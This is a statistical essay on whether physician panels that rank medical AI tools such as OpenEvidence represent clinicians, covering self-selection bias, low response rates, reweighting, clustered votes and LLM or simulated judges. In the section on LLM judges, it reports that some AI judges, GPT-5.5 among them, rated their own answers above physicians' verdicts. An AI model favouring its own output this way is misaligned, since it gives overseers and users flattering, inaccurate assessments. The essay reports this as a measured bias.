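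A company that runs a panel can influence the result without altering any votes, by taking questions from its own users, choosing criteria on which its product is strong, and deciding which physicians to invite and when to run the comparison. OpenEvidence sought a comparison after a damaging result, and companies have more reason to pay for a study they expect to win. An agreement to publish the study whatever the result would reduce this problem, particularly if independent researchers chose the questions.

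A hospital that has invested in its own version of GPT would also welcome evidence that general-purpose models are good enough. The companies that make those models benefit when researchers use the companies' benchmarks and LLM judges. One *Nature Medicine* reviewer complained, "We are being played by the tech companies."

Companies also influence the evidence by controlling access to their products. The NOHARM researchers at first had to enter questions into the clinical tools by hand. After they published sample cases, their grading rubric and code, OpenEvidence, Doximity and two other companies provided API access. UpToDate's tool is not in the results, and its owner says it assesses access requests carefully.

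Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company would grant access case by case, and only if it could give researchers notes on how to do the work properly. Such notes could prevent technical mistakes like those that copying from a website may cause. They could also steer researchers towards questions that suit the product. A team that refused the notes might have to go back to typing in every query by hand.

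## Can a self-selected panel stand in for the clinical population?

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians to recruit raters for the national study, and 149 completed the evaluation. Those 149 may not represent the other 11,851 if physicians who take part in such surveys prefer different answers than physicians who don't. Whether the panel is representative also depends on which clinicians the ranking should represent.

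### Licensed clinicians, AI users and users of one tool

The broadest target population is everyone with a licence. Young, Pei and colleagues counted 1,082,187 actively licensed US physicians in the Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 census (*FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024*, 2025).

A narrower target population is physicians who already use AI at work. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents had at least one AI application in their practice, 9% were unsure and 19% had none. The association's headline figure of 81% combines the users with the unsure. Only 39% used AI to summarise medical research and standards of care, the use closest to the questions in the national study. If these percentages held for all licensed physicians, about 780,000 would have at least one AI application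 in their practice and about 420,000 would use AI to summarise research and standards of care.

The group that uses one particular tool is narrower still. Estimates of the share of US physicians who use OpenEvidence vary widely. Spichak gives the company's figure as 40%, while Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) gives a much higher figure in its title. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 covered 556,200 physicians who had sent the platform questions since January 2024, or 51% of the physicians in the census. The estimates may differ because some include people who tried the tool once and others count only regular users.

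Which clinicians to ask depends on the decision. A hospital that plans to give one tool to all its staff needs to know what all of them would think of it, including those who now avoid AI. A company that wants to please its customers can reasonably ask only its customers. But existing users are a poor choice for comparing a tool with its rivals, because they have already chosen it.

A ranking could also give equal weight to each question instead of each clinician. Nonalgorithmic reports that nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked OpenEvidence more questions per month than physicians did, so they would count for more in such a ranking. The share of questions outside the clinician's own field ranged from 35% to 88% across specialties and was highest in emergency medicine. The specialty-matched raters that Feng and colleagues used may therefore know more about the subject than many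 of the clinicians who would read the answers in practice.

### What a 1.2% response rate permits

Suppose the target population is simply the 12,000 physicians on OpenEvidence's mailing list. If r is the share who took part, the average for everyone on the list is

r × (respondents' mean) + (1 − r) × (non-respondents' mean)

Subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives the bias, which is the error from treating the respondents' mean as everyone's:

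bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

If respondents and non-respondents differ by 20 points, a 90% response rate produces a bias of two points. In the national study, 214 physicians responded (1.8%) and 149 finished (1.2%). At that completion rate, the same difference would produce a bias of 19.8 points.

Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said, but a win difference cannot go below −100 or above +100. OpenEvidence led by 24.7 points on accuracy. If every non-respondent had preferred the rival answer every time, the average for all 12,000 would be

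0.0124 × 24.7 + 0.9876 × (−100) ≈ −98

If every non-respondent had preferred OpenEvidence every time, the average would be about +99. So unless we assume something about the non-respondents, the result is compatible with nearly any opinion among the physicians on the list.

This calculation is only an illustration. It treats all raters equally, but Feng and colleagues analysed comparisons, and some raters completed many more than others (mean 7.8, standard deviation 4.0). The 24.7-point figure also comes from the 100 raters who saw answers without citations.

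The published confidence interval is far narrower than these bounds. Feng and colleagues treated the raters as a sample from a larger population and reported a 95% interval of 18.4 to 30.7 points for OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy. That interval accounts for chance variation in which physicians were sampled, but it assumes the sample was random, so it makes no allowance for a link between taking part and preferring OpenEvidence.

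Worst-case bounds are more useful when most people answer. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* describes a survey of clinicians who care for inpatients at a large academic medical centre. Of the 70 clinicians invited, 54 responded (77%), and 36 of these used AI in their clinical work. The share of users among all 70 therefore lies between 51%, if none of the 16 non-respondents used AI, and 74%, if all of them did. Either way, most of the group used AI. Just over 80% of the physicians emailed would have had to take part to establish OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy with the same certainty.

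The extremes of −98 and +99 are implausible because they require thousands of physicians to agree in every comparison. For the lead to disappear, the non-respondents would have to be almost evenly split, with an average of −0.3. That is 25 points less favourable to OpenEvidence than the average among the physicians who took part.

### When low response does no harm

A survey result is biased if the physicians who take part tend to prefer different models from those who don't. A low response rate alone does not prove that they do.

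Suppose half the physicians on a list favour OpenEvidence by 40 points and the other half are evenly split, so the true average is 20 points. If 1.2% of each half take part, the panel's average will also be 20, apart from chance variation. If 1.6% of OpenEvidence's supporters take part but only 0.8% of the others do, supporters will make up two thirds of the panel and the panel's average will be 26.7.

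Multiplying both participation rates by 50, to 80% and 40%, leaves the result exactly as biased, because supporters are still twice as likely to take part. More generally, if each physician has some chance of taking part, the expected bias is approximately

bias = covariance(chance of taking part, preference) / average chance of taking part

The covariance measures how much physicians' preferences and their chances of taking part rise and fall together. It is zero when the two are unrelated, even if the chances are tiny. A high response rate helps because it limits how much the chances can differ. When 90% of a list takes part, the rates for two equal halves can differ by at most 20 points (100% against 80%), which would bias the average in this example by only 2.2 points.

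Physicians ignore surveys for many reasons that have little to do with AI models. OpenEvidence sent its emails between June 16 and June 21, when some physicians were presumably on holiday or on call, and others may never have seen them. Physicians who join a study of AI tools may like AI more than their colleagues do, but this affects a pairwise comparison only if they also favour a particular kind of answer.

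Other reasons are more worrying. OpenEvidence's payment may have attracted some physicians more than others. If physicians could tell who sent the email, those who distrusted the company may have deleted it.

### OpenEvidence users and non-users

The study measured whether physicians already used OpenEvidence, which could easily affect both participation and preference. The company emailed both physicians who were active on the platform and physicians who had never had an account.

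| | Emailed | Responded | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 5,025 | 121 (2.4%) | 78 (1.6%) |
| Never had an account | 6,975 | 93 (1.3%) | 71 (1.0%) |

OpenEvidence users made up 42% of the physicians emailed but 52% of the panel, because they were about one and a half times as likely as non-users to finish. They also favoured OpenEvidence's answers more strongly than non-users did, despite the blinding. The appendix to Feng and colleagues' paper gives OpenEvidence's win difference in each group.

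| Quality | Users | Non-users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +33.8 | +22.6 | 11.2 |
| Clinical utility | +41.2 | +28.7 | 12.5 |
| Source quality | +46.7 | +44.3 | 2.4 |
| Completeness | +44.3 | +30.6 | 13.7 |
| Verifiability | +40.6 | +33.7 | 6.9 |

These figures combine raters who saw citations with raters who did not, so the two accuracy figures don't average to the 24.7 points of the main analysis. Treating the two groups as independent gives the 11.2-point gap a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 21 points. Users may be accustomed to OpenEvidence's style, or they may have chosen the tool because they already liked that kind of answer.

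Both conditions for bias are therefore present, but the effect is small. If 40% of physicians use OpenEvidence, as the company estimates, the share of users on the panel is 12 percentage points too high. Correcting that share would shift the result by 12% of the gap between users and non-users. The shift would be 1.3 points on accuracy and 1.6 on completeness, where the gap is widest. The next table shows how OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy would change with the share of users.

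| Share of users | Lead on accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6 |
| 40% (the company's estimate) | 27.1 |
| 52% (the panel) | 28.4 |
| Two thirds (the higher estimate) | 30.1 |
| All | 33.8 |

The disagreement about how many physicians use OpenEvidence therefore changes the result by only three points. Users and non-users both preferred its answers on all five qualities, so it would rank first with any mix of the two. User status alone is very unlikely to explain why the national panel ranked it first.

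Lower places in the ranking are more sensitive to the share of users. On accuracy, users rated Gemini slightly above Claude (−4.4 against −5.8), while non-users rated Claude higher (−3.6 against −4.6). Gemini comes second by a quarter of a point with 52% users, but Claude comes second by a few hundredths of a point with 40%. Neither margin is meaningful, because the intervals extend about eight points or more in each direction, but the two models would still swap places on a leaderboard that showed only their order.

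### Traits that the study did not measure

The correction for user status assumes that the 71 non-users on the panel had the same preferences as non-users in general. But they were 1.0% of the non-users OpenEvidence emailed, so the bias formula applies to them too. If non-users in general were evenly split, a population with 40% users would favour OpenEvidence by 13.5 points on accuracy instead of 27.1, even if the figure for users was right.

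The recruitment plan also seems to have left out physicians who had an account but stopped using it, and they may have the most specific complaints about the tool. In the *JAMA* data, 952,008 clinicians had used OpenEvidence at some point, and 703,265 of them were active in June 2026. About a quarter were inactive that month, although some of these are probably occasional users who will return.

Some other trait could in principle reverse the result, but it would have to be much more powerful than user status. The shift that any one trait causes is

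shift = (share of the panel with the trait − share of the population with it) × difference in lead between those with and without it

Suppose 90% of the panel habitually checked references, compared with 30% of all physicians. For OpenEvidence's 24.7-point lead on the panel to disappear among all physicians, those with the habit would have to favour it by about 29 points and those without the habit would have to favour its rivals by about 12. That difference of 41 points is nearly four times the one between users and non-users. A single trait seems unlikely to have so large an effect, though several weaker ones could add up to it. With the same shares, a difference of about eight points would be enough to erase a five-point lead, and the difference between users and non-users was larger than that on three of the five qualities.

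The panel differs more visibly from the workforce in its specialty mix. The recruiters set each specialty's share of the invitations to match its share of the question set, and the final sample was within about 0.2 percentage points of that target. The question set began with 100 questions for each of 36 specialties, regardless of how many physicians work in each. Cardiology, gastroenterology, and cancer and blood medicine had the most questions in the final benchmark. This mix suits a study that needs specialists for every topic, but Feng and colleagues did not design it to represent the workforce.

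### Who uses AI, and who answers surveys about it

If the target population is clinicians who use AI, the panel should resemble those users, who differ from the overall workforce. The *JAMA* study has the most data on them. It covered about 950,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and found that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to over 700,000 in June 2026.

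Physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most relative to their numbers. Nonalgorithmic reports a use ratio of 2.54 for them, so if they made up 10% of the workforce, they would account for about 25% of the use. The ratio for residents and fellows was 1.84. A French-language article, *OpenEvidence* (2026), adds that internists and family physicians were also among the heaviest users. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the data cover only that company's product, so users of general-purpose models may differ.

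The hospital survey found no clear link between experience and AI use, which was 69% among clinicians with up to six years in practice and 61% among those with seven or more (p = 0.54). But the survey had only 54 respondents, so the true rate among the less experienced group could plausibly be anywhere from 19 points lower to 35 points higher than among the more experienced group. The two studies also measured different things, and young physicians might consult AI far more often than their seniors without being much more likely to use it at all.

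Differences in AI use between professions can reverse within a year. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 43% of doctors and 34% of nurses had never used AI at work in 2025, compared with 9% and 18% in 2026. Wolters Kluwer owns UpToDate and has an interest in showing rapid adoption. But if the figures are roughly right, a panel that matched AI users in 2025 would have had the wrong mix of professions by 2026.

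Surveys of AI use also have a non-response problem, because people who are interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Of the 1,692 physicians who took part in the American Medical Association's survey, 1,685 answered a question about using AI outside work, but the figures on AI in their practices include only 1,342. If the association asked all 1,692 about their practices, and the missing 350 were all non-users, the share of users would fall from 72% to 57%. If the 350 were all users, it would rise to 78%. These bounds cover only the physicians who took part, so the uncertainty about physicians in general is greater. A panel selected to match the survey's share of AI users would reproduce any error in that estimate.

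### How MedArena compares with the workforce

MedArena has no response rate because there is no list of people who declined. Even if all 357 voters were US physicians, they would make up only 0.03% of licensed US physicians, so the bias from using them to represent that whole group would nearly equal the difference between them and the physicians who didn't vote. The site's figures allow a partial comparison between voters and the workforce.

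| | MedArena | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 years' experience | 19% | About half of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey |
| Physicians | Over 84% of those who gave their credentials | 58% of the OpenEvidence users in the *JAMA* study |
| Women | Not reported | 39% of licensed US physicians |
| Trained outside the US | Not reported | 23% of licensed US physicians |

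MedArena's users are clearly less experienced than US physicians in general, although Wu and colleagues describe them as experienced. Physicians in the American Medical Association's survey had a median of 20 years in practice, not counting residency or fellowship. MedArena counts years with a licence, which can include part of a physician's training, so a like-for-like comparison would probably show a larger gap.

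Young and colleagues' census of licensed physicians suggests that MedArena underrepresents doctors with more than 20 years of experience. The census reports a mean age of 51.8 and puts nearly a third of physicians at 60 or older. Most people of that age who trained at the usual time have been doctors for well over 20 years, so the share of licensed physicians with that much experience should be at least 30%, compared with 19% on MedArena. The comparison is imperfect because MedArena's figure includes some clinicians who are not physicians and some who work outside the US.

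The shortage of senior physicians could change the ranking if their preferences differed enough from those of the other panel members. In the Chengdu study, seniority changed the gaps between models but not their order. If senior physicians preferred one model to another 80% of the time and everyone else did so 65% of the time, a panel with 19% senior members would prefer it 68% of the time. Raising their share to 50% would increase this to 72.5%, and the same model would still lead.

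MedArena's panel may be a better match for clinicians who use AI, since the heaviest users of OpenEvidence, like MedArena's panelists, are early in their careers. But the panel has too few nurse practitioners and physician assistants to match that group. They made up 42% of the clinicians in the *JAMA* study, while non-physicians of all kinds made up less than 16% of the MedArena panelists who gave their credentials.

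Doximity makes a stronger claim for its own panel. Its report on DoxGPT calls the respondents "broadly representative" because over 80% of US clinicians belong to its network. In that survey, physicians chose DoxGPT's answer as the best in 61% of comparisons and OpenEvidence's in 26%. But the 80% figure describes the clinicians Doximity could have invited. The participants were all first-time users of DoxGPT, were paid, and chose which other tool to compare it with. The report does not give the number invited.

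The bias formula shows why a large membership list is weak evidence that a panel represents clinicians. If the list covers 80% of clinicians, omitting the rest can bias the result by at most a fifth of the difference between members and non-members. But if only 1% of members take part, their self-selection can bias it by 99% of the difference between participants and non-participants.

US researchers already have lists with good coverage. OpenEvidence used one from the data company IQVIA that has contact details for the large majority of licensed physicians with an NPI. The American Medical Association keeps records on every MD in the country and most DOs, and has made them available through licensed database companies for more than 60 years. A better list would have helped the national study little, because more than 98% of the physicians emailed did not respond.

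## How could a panel be made to speak for the profession?

Organisers can recruit raters more carefully or adjust the results afterwards. Careful recruitment is expensive, and adjustment works only for traits the organisers recorded, so a good panel needs some of both.

### Recruiting the panel

Inviting clinicians at random from a register gives everyone on it a known chance of being asked. This prevents a platform's own users from dominating the invitations, but it doesn't solve the problem of people ignoring them. The national study recruited from such a list, and hardly any of the physicians invited finished the survey.

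It may be better to invite fewer people and follow up more persistently. Organisers could get 150 raters by emailing 12,000 physicians once, or by picking 250 at random and writing, phoning and offering money until 150 of them (60%) had taken part. Chance error would be about the same, because both panels have 150 members. But if participants and non-participants differed by 20 points, the bias would be 8 points with the smaller list and almost 20 with the larger one.

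Quotas fix the number of raters of each kind, such as 20 internists and 10 surgeons. They correct a panel's visible make-up, but they don't make the internists who agree to take part typical of internists in general. The largest recent example, from outside medicine, is *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), in which 23,404 people in the US and Britain compared chatbots, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Everyone came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, so no set of quotas could show what people who would never join such a platform prefer.

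Payment helps if it brings in clinicians who have no particular interest in AI. A fee that attracts a resident may not interest a senior surgeon, so organisers may have to offer more to the groups that respond least. The raters in the national study were paid, so payment is not enough by itself.

Following up non-respondents attacks the problem most directly. The organisers choose a random sample of the people who did not reply and put most of their effort into those. Suppose they had chosen 300 of the 11,851 physicians who did not finish the national study, persuaded 210 of them to take part, and found that these 210 favoured OpenEvidence by 10 points on accuracy. If the 210 were typical of the rest, the average for the whole list would be

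0.0124 × 24.7 + 0.9876 × 10 ≈ 10.2

The original panel would hardly affect the answer. The 90 who refused again could still hold any opinion, so without assumptions about them the average could lie anywhere from −22 to +37, before allowing for chance. This range is much narrower than the −98 to +99 without a follow-up, but it still does not prove that OpenEvidence leads. Paying the 210 physicians $150 each for an hour's work, the top rate in Mercor's physician listing, would cost $31,500.

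### Reweighting the panel

Post-stratification reweights the raters so that known groups count in proportion to their share of the target population. Suppose MedArena's ranking is meant to represent clinicians who use AI, and that the OpenEvidence users in the *JAMA* study have the same mix of professions as those clinicians. The shares below are approximately real, but the win differences are invented.

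| | Share of panel | Share of target population | Weight | Win difference of model A over model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 84% | 58% | 0.69 | +10 |
| Other clinicians | 16% | 42% | 2.6 | −20 |

Each weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Without weights, A leads by 0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 20, or 5.2 points. With weights, the calculation becomes 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 20, or −2.6, so B leads by 2.6 points.

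The correction makes the result less precise, because a few people now count for a lot. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision is

effective number of raters = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

For MedArena's 357 voters, this gives about 240. The voters in each group have to be typical of that group, as with the correction for user status. If the nurse practitioners and physician assistants on MedArena are not typical, weighting them more heavily only gives their unusual preferences more influence.

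### Estimating the preferences of small groups

Weighting becomes unworkable when the organisers want to correct for several traits at once. Thirty specialties, three bands of experience and whether or not the rater has an OpenEvidence account make 180 combinations. The national study had 149 raters, so many combinations would be empty, and weighting cannot correct for a group with no raters.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with this in two steps. First, a regression estimates the preference of every kind of clinician from their traits, and pulls groups with little data towards the average. Then the analyst averages these estimates, counting each combination of traits by its share of the target population. In the simplest version of the first step,

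estimate for a group = w × (group's own average) + (1 − w) × (overall average)

w = n / (n + variance within groups / variance between groups)

where n is the number of comparisons from that group. Suppose single comparisons have a standard deviation of 70 points and the true averages of the specialties have one of 10 points. The ratio of the variances is then 49. If OpenEvidence leads by 25 points overall but trails by 40 in five comparisons by kidney specialists, w is 5/54, and the estimate for kidney specialists is a lead of 19 points. If it trails by 40 in 100 comparisons, w is 100/149, and the estimate is a deficit of 19 points. Five comparisons hardly change the estimate, while a hundred reverse it.

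The method limits the effect of chance on the estimates, but it also gives a small specialty an estimate close to everyone else's, even when its tastes truly differ. The analyst also needs to know how many clinicians have each combination of traits. A register may list specialty and age, but it won't record whether a doctor distrusts AI companies or habitually checks references, so the method can't correct for self-selection on such traits.

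### A ranking for each group of voters

A weighted average can hide the fact that groups disagree. Adding group terms to the Bradley-Terry model brings such disagreements out. For a rater in group g,

log-odds that model i beats model j = (strength i − strength j) + (shift ig − shift jg)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of a win. Without the shifts, this is the basic Bradley-Terry model. A model's strength is how well it does on average across the groups, and a shift is how much better or worse it does with one group. To separate the two, the analyst makes the shifts add up to zero across the groups for each model and across the models for each group.

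In the invented example from the start, model A won 65% of comparisons judged by hospital specialists and 40% of those judged by family physicians. These rates correspond to log-odds of 0.619 and −0.405. The gap in strength is their midpoint, 0.107, and the gap in shifts is 0.512 for the specialists and −0.512 for the family physicians. Each gap in shifts is almost five times the size of the gap in strength, so whether A leads overall depends on who votes. A group reverses the order of two models when its gap in shifts is larger in size than their gap in strength and has the opposite sign.

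Thirty specialties and four AI systems would need 87 independent shifts in addition to three independent strengths, but the national study had only 1,156 comparisons. Analysts therefore pull the shifts towards zero, as in multilevel regression, and estimate from the data how widely they vary. One leaderboard is enough for everyone if the spread is close to zero, but the organisers should publish a ranking for each group if it is large.

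Petrova and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with an extra term for ties, and weighted the results to match the US and British censuses. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over. The participants were members of the public, and only 13% of their conversations were about health, so clinicians may not divide by age in the same way. But the panels of a few hundred clinicians described so far would struggle to detect any such pattern.

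Feng and colleagues released the ratings, so other researchers could fit a group term for OpenEvidence users. A specialty term would be harder to interpret, because specialty matching mixes raters' tastes with each system's performance in their field.

### Votes from the same person

The usual confidence interval is calculated as if every vote were independent. But a physician who dislikes long answers will probably dislike them every time, so we learn less from eight votes by one physician than from one vote by each of eight physicians. Votes on the same question are also related, because the raters may be reacting to the same mistake.

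If each rater casts m votes, and any two votes by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of votes = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Raters in the national study completed an average of 7.8 comparisons. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 and equal workloads, the divisor is 1.34, so the 1,156 comparisons are equivalent to about 860 independent ones. Confidence intervals should then be about 16% wider than if all the comparisons were independent. Workloads were in fact uneven, with a standard deviation of 4.0 comparisons per rater, which lowers the effective number to about 800. With a correlation of 0.2 and equal workloads, it would be about 490.

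The formula also caps the effective number of votes at the number of raters divided by the correlation, ρ, however many votes each rater casts. At a correlation of 0.05, a panel of 12 is equivalent to at most 240 independent votes, compared with nearly 3,000 for a panel of 149.

Nobody has to guess the correlation to get an honest interval. Resampling by rater, also called a cluster bootstrap, works as follows:

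1. From a panel of 149, a computer draws 149 raters at random, putting each back after the draw, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Each rater drawn brings along all of their votes.
3. The computer recalculates the ranking.
4. It repeats this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Feng and colleagues resampled by question in their main analysis and by rater as a check. The intervals for OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy were almost identical (18.4 to 30.8 points by question and 18.4 to 30.7 by rater), so repeated votes by the same physicians do not seem to have made that result look much more precise than it is.

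The estimates for the other systems changed more, although resampling should not shift an estimate. Claude's win difference on accuracy fell from −1.5 to −7.5. When all pairs of systems count equally, the four win differences must add up to zero, because each win for one system is a loss for another. They add up to zero in the main analysis but to −10.4 in the analysis by rater. The analysis by rater probably lacked the correction for showing OpenEvidence more often than the other systems, so Claude's drop is not evidence that a few raters who judged many answers had raised its score.

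Resampling widens the interval, but heavy voters keep their influence on the ranking. Capping the number of votes counted per person reduces that influence. If 20 MedArena users had cast 20 votes each, for example, a cap of 10 would reduce their share of the total from 25% to 15%, assuming nobody else exceeded the limit. Feng and colleagues effectively set a cap by assigning each physician at most 18 questions. The strictest version gives every rater equal weight, but then a person who voted once in a hurry has as much influence as one who compared 20 pairs. Organisers should choose the cap before they see which models it favours.

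### LLM judges

Some groups will still supply too few raters, so researchers have tested whether language models could stand in for them. In the national study, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers that the physicians had compared. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each model's ranking of the four systems matched the physicians' ranking. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. Averaged over the five qualities, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. Combining the models' verdicts gave a tau of −0.07.

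Four systems make six pairs, so the averages are based on 30 pairs in total. Assuming there were no ties, Gemini ranked 22 of them in the same order as the physicians, GPT-5.5 ranked 12 and the jury 14. The judges generally agreed with the physicians about the best system, and the physicians gave some of the others very similar scores. Their accuracy scores for Claude and Gemini were only 0.6 points apart.

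GPT-5.5's low score is more worrying because it comes largely from rating its own answers highly, when the physicians had ranked them last. All the judges' results were also more lopsided than the physicians', which may be partly because the prompt reserved ties for indistinguishable answers.

Judges have done better on other tasks. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), they decided whether a model had given in to a simulated emergency patient's demands. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o classified how strongly an answer urged the patient to see a doctor. *DischargeBench* (2026) covers conversations in which a model prepares a simulated patient to leave hospital. The table also includes two benchmarks from earlier sections, the German open-response questions and MedHELM. The statistics differ, so the figures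 are best compared within each row.

| Study | What the judge did | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SycoEval-EM* | Decide whether the model gave in | kappa 0.94 to 0.96 | kappa 0.94 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Mark answers correct or incorrect | kappa 0.69 | kappa 0.71 |
| Reis and colleagues | Grade referral advice on five levels | weighted kappa 0.42 to 0.71 | weighted kappa 0.58 to 0.76 |
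| *MedHELM* | Score accuracy, completeness and clarity | ICC 0.47 | ICC 0.43 |
| *DischargeBench* | Score the quality of conversations | rank correlation 0.28 | rank correlation 0.21 |

#### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the variation. Whether a model gave in to a demand is close to a matter of fact, and the judges of the German questions had a reference answer. Judges choosing between two good answers have neither a near-factual question nor a reference answer to guide them.

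Even on the easier tasks, the judges were poor at recording doubt or evasion. The clinicians in *SycoEval-EM* classified 5% and 11% of conversations as the model avoiding the issue, while the jury never used that category. Seven of the nine judges that Philipp and colleagues tested abstained on at most 0.51% of answers, whereas the physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder.

Agreement between clinicians is also a low standard to match when they agree poorly. On 56 answers, MedHELM's jury of three models agreed with clinicians more closely (0.47) than clinicians agreed with each other (0.43). But so did BERTScore (0.44), an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference answer, which cannot detect a dangerous dose. The jury also averages its three models' scores, which removes some of the noise present in a single clinician's scores.

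The physicians in *DischargeBench* agreed very closely on the general level of quality (0.87, on a statistic that corrects for chance), and the judge came close (0.82). But neither the physicians nor the judge agreed well on which conversations were better than others, and a leaderboard depends on that ranking.

Researchers can also choose a lenient measure of agreement with experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an LLM judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The first measure is more lenient because, when experts disagree, a wider range of verdicts will match at least one of them.

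An AI judge can agree acceptably with doctors on average and still be unreliable on particular models. GPT-4o agreed with the doctors on Claude's answers about as well as the two doctors agreed with each other (0.60 versus 0.58), but it did much worse on Grok's (0.42 versus 0.71). If its errors on Grok's answers all went in one direction, they would move Grok up or down a ranking. Reis and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it did best of five candidates on the same sample, so these figures probably overstate its agreement slightly.

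Models used as judges can also favour their own answers. In the German study, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic self-preference on four tasks with published rubrics, possibly because detailed criteria leave less room for it.

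The evidence from larger physician panels is less encouraging. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which more than 400 physicians rated answers to real cases, and their ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. It also cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best judge reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and a jury did only slightly better.

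A jury cancels out errors that differ between its members, but not errors they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more permissive than the stricter of two clinicians. A rule accepting any answer that at least two judges approved had a kappa of 0.30 with that clinician, compared with 0.55 for the best single judge and 0.56 for a rule requiring all four to approve. These figures come from 50 answers and have wide intervals.

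However, juries can work well. The jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) matched the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel scored only 30 cases and the jury scored 300.

#### Teaching a judge one panel's standards

A model's strictness as a judge changes from task to task, so researchers cannot correct for it by adding a constant to its scores. Buckley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave answers to one set of difficult published cases an average score of 71%, while physicians gave them 88%. On emergency cases, the model gave higher scores than the physicians did, 82% against 78%.

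Buckley and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores. Training on 2 to 46 scored cases per task raised its agreement with the physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the hardest rubric, agreement rose from 46% to 61%, close to the 67% agreement between physicians. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading.

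They suggest using the method to swap one panel's preferences for another's, for example by replacing generalists with specialists or by retraining on a few cases that local physicians have scored. They have not yet tested this. If it works, a small, carefully recruited panel would be much more useful, because the judge could apply that panel's standards to thousands of answers.

A trained judge would copy an unrepresentative panel just as faithfully. PrecepTron's training data came from 11 grading physicians. (The 160 clinicians in its dataset wrote answers and did not grade them.)

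Training works better for some criteria than for others. The judge in *AI Consilium* has separate instructions for each criterion, tuned to match six physicians' ratings on a scale from 0 to 3. On cases not used for tuning, this roughly halved the judge's average error on factual grounding, from 1.22 to 0.63, but left its error on the final clinical conclusion at 1.67. That is a larger error than a judge could make by always answering 1.5, although the published figure apparently includes penalties for missing scores. An organiser would therefore have to check a judge against clinicians on each criterion before using it.

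### Simulated physicians

A more ambitious idea is to have a model play many different physicians. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 survey in which 137 primary care physicians had decided which preventive services to discuss with two imaginary patients. They wrote 137 profiles matching the physicians' mix of sex, age, experience, working hours and type of practice, and had seven models answer the survey in each role.

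The models' rankings of the services had an average correlation of 0.83 with the real physicians' rankings. The figure is high partly because it compares group averages, which mostly hide individual differences. The models reproduced the pattern 94% of the time for services on which at least three quarters of the physicians made the same choice, but only 21% of the time when the physicians were more evenly split. In those cases, 38% of the real physicians but only 9% of the simulated ones prioritized advice about diet, exercise or weight.

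The simulated physicians also varied much less than real ones. For the first patient in a short visit, the typical standard deviation of their ratings was 0.55 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.39 for the physicians. A short profile evidently captures little of what makes physicians disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 11 of 25 real physicians had clearly uneven priorities among values such as patients' autonomy and avoiding harm. Age and specialty alone would be unlikely to predict those priorities.

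Organisers could use simulated physicians to try out a questionnaire before paying real ones. Simulated physicians are least suitable for filling gaps in a panel, because the missing groups matter only if their preferences differ from everyone else's, and the simulation tends to reduce such differences. Avnat and colleagues also studied decisions about patients, so it is unknown whether simulated physicians would rank AI answers as real ones do.

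### What a panel study should report

Philipp and colleagues note that no established study-design checklist applied directly to their benchmark. Several existing guidelines cover parts of the problem. Under GRRAS, the 2011 guidelines for studies of reliability and agreement, researchers should define the population of raters and describe their sampling, training and experience. CHERRIES, a 2004 checklist for online surveys, covers incentives, participation and completion rates, and safeguards against duplicate entries. Under TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025 for studies of language models in healthcare, researchers should report how many people labelled the data, their backgrounds and how well they agreed.

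Applied to a panel that ranks medical AI, these guidelines suggest that organisers should report:

- the target population and the list from which they invited raters
- how many clinicians they invited, how many replied and how many finished, separately for groups such as users and non-users of the products
- the raters' professions, specialties, years in practice and countries, next to the same figures for the target population
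- how they checked credentials, what they paid, who provided the money, and any ties between the raters and the companies
- how many votes each rater cast, and what share came from the most active tenth
- agreement between raters, with the name of the statistic and whether it describes one rater or an average
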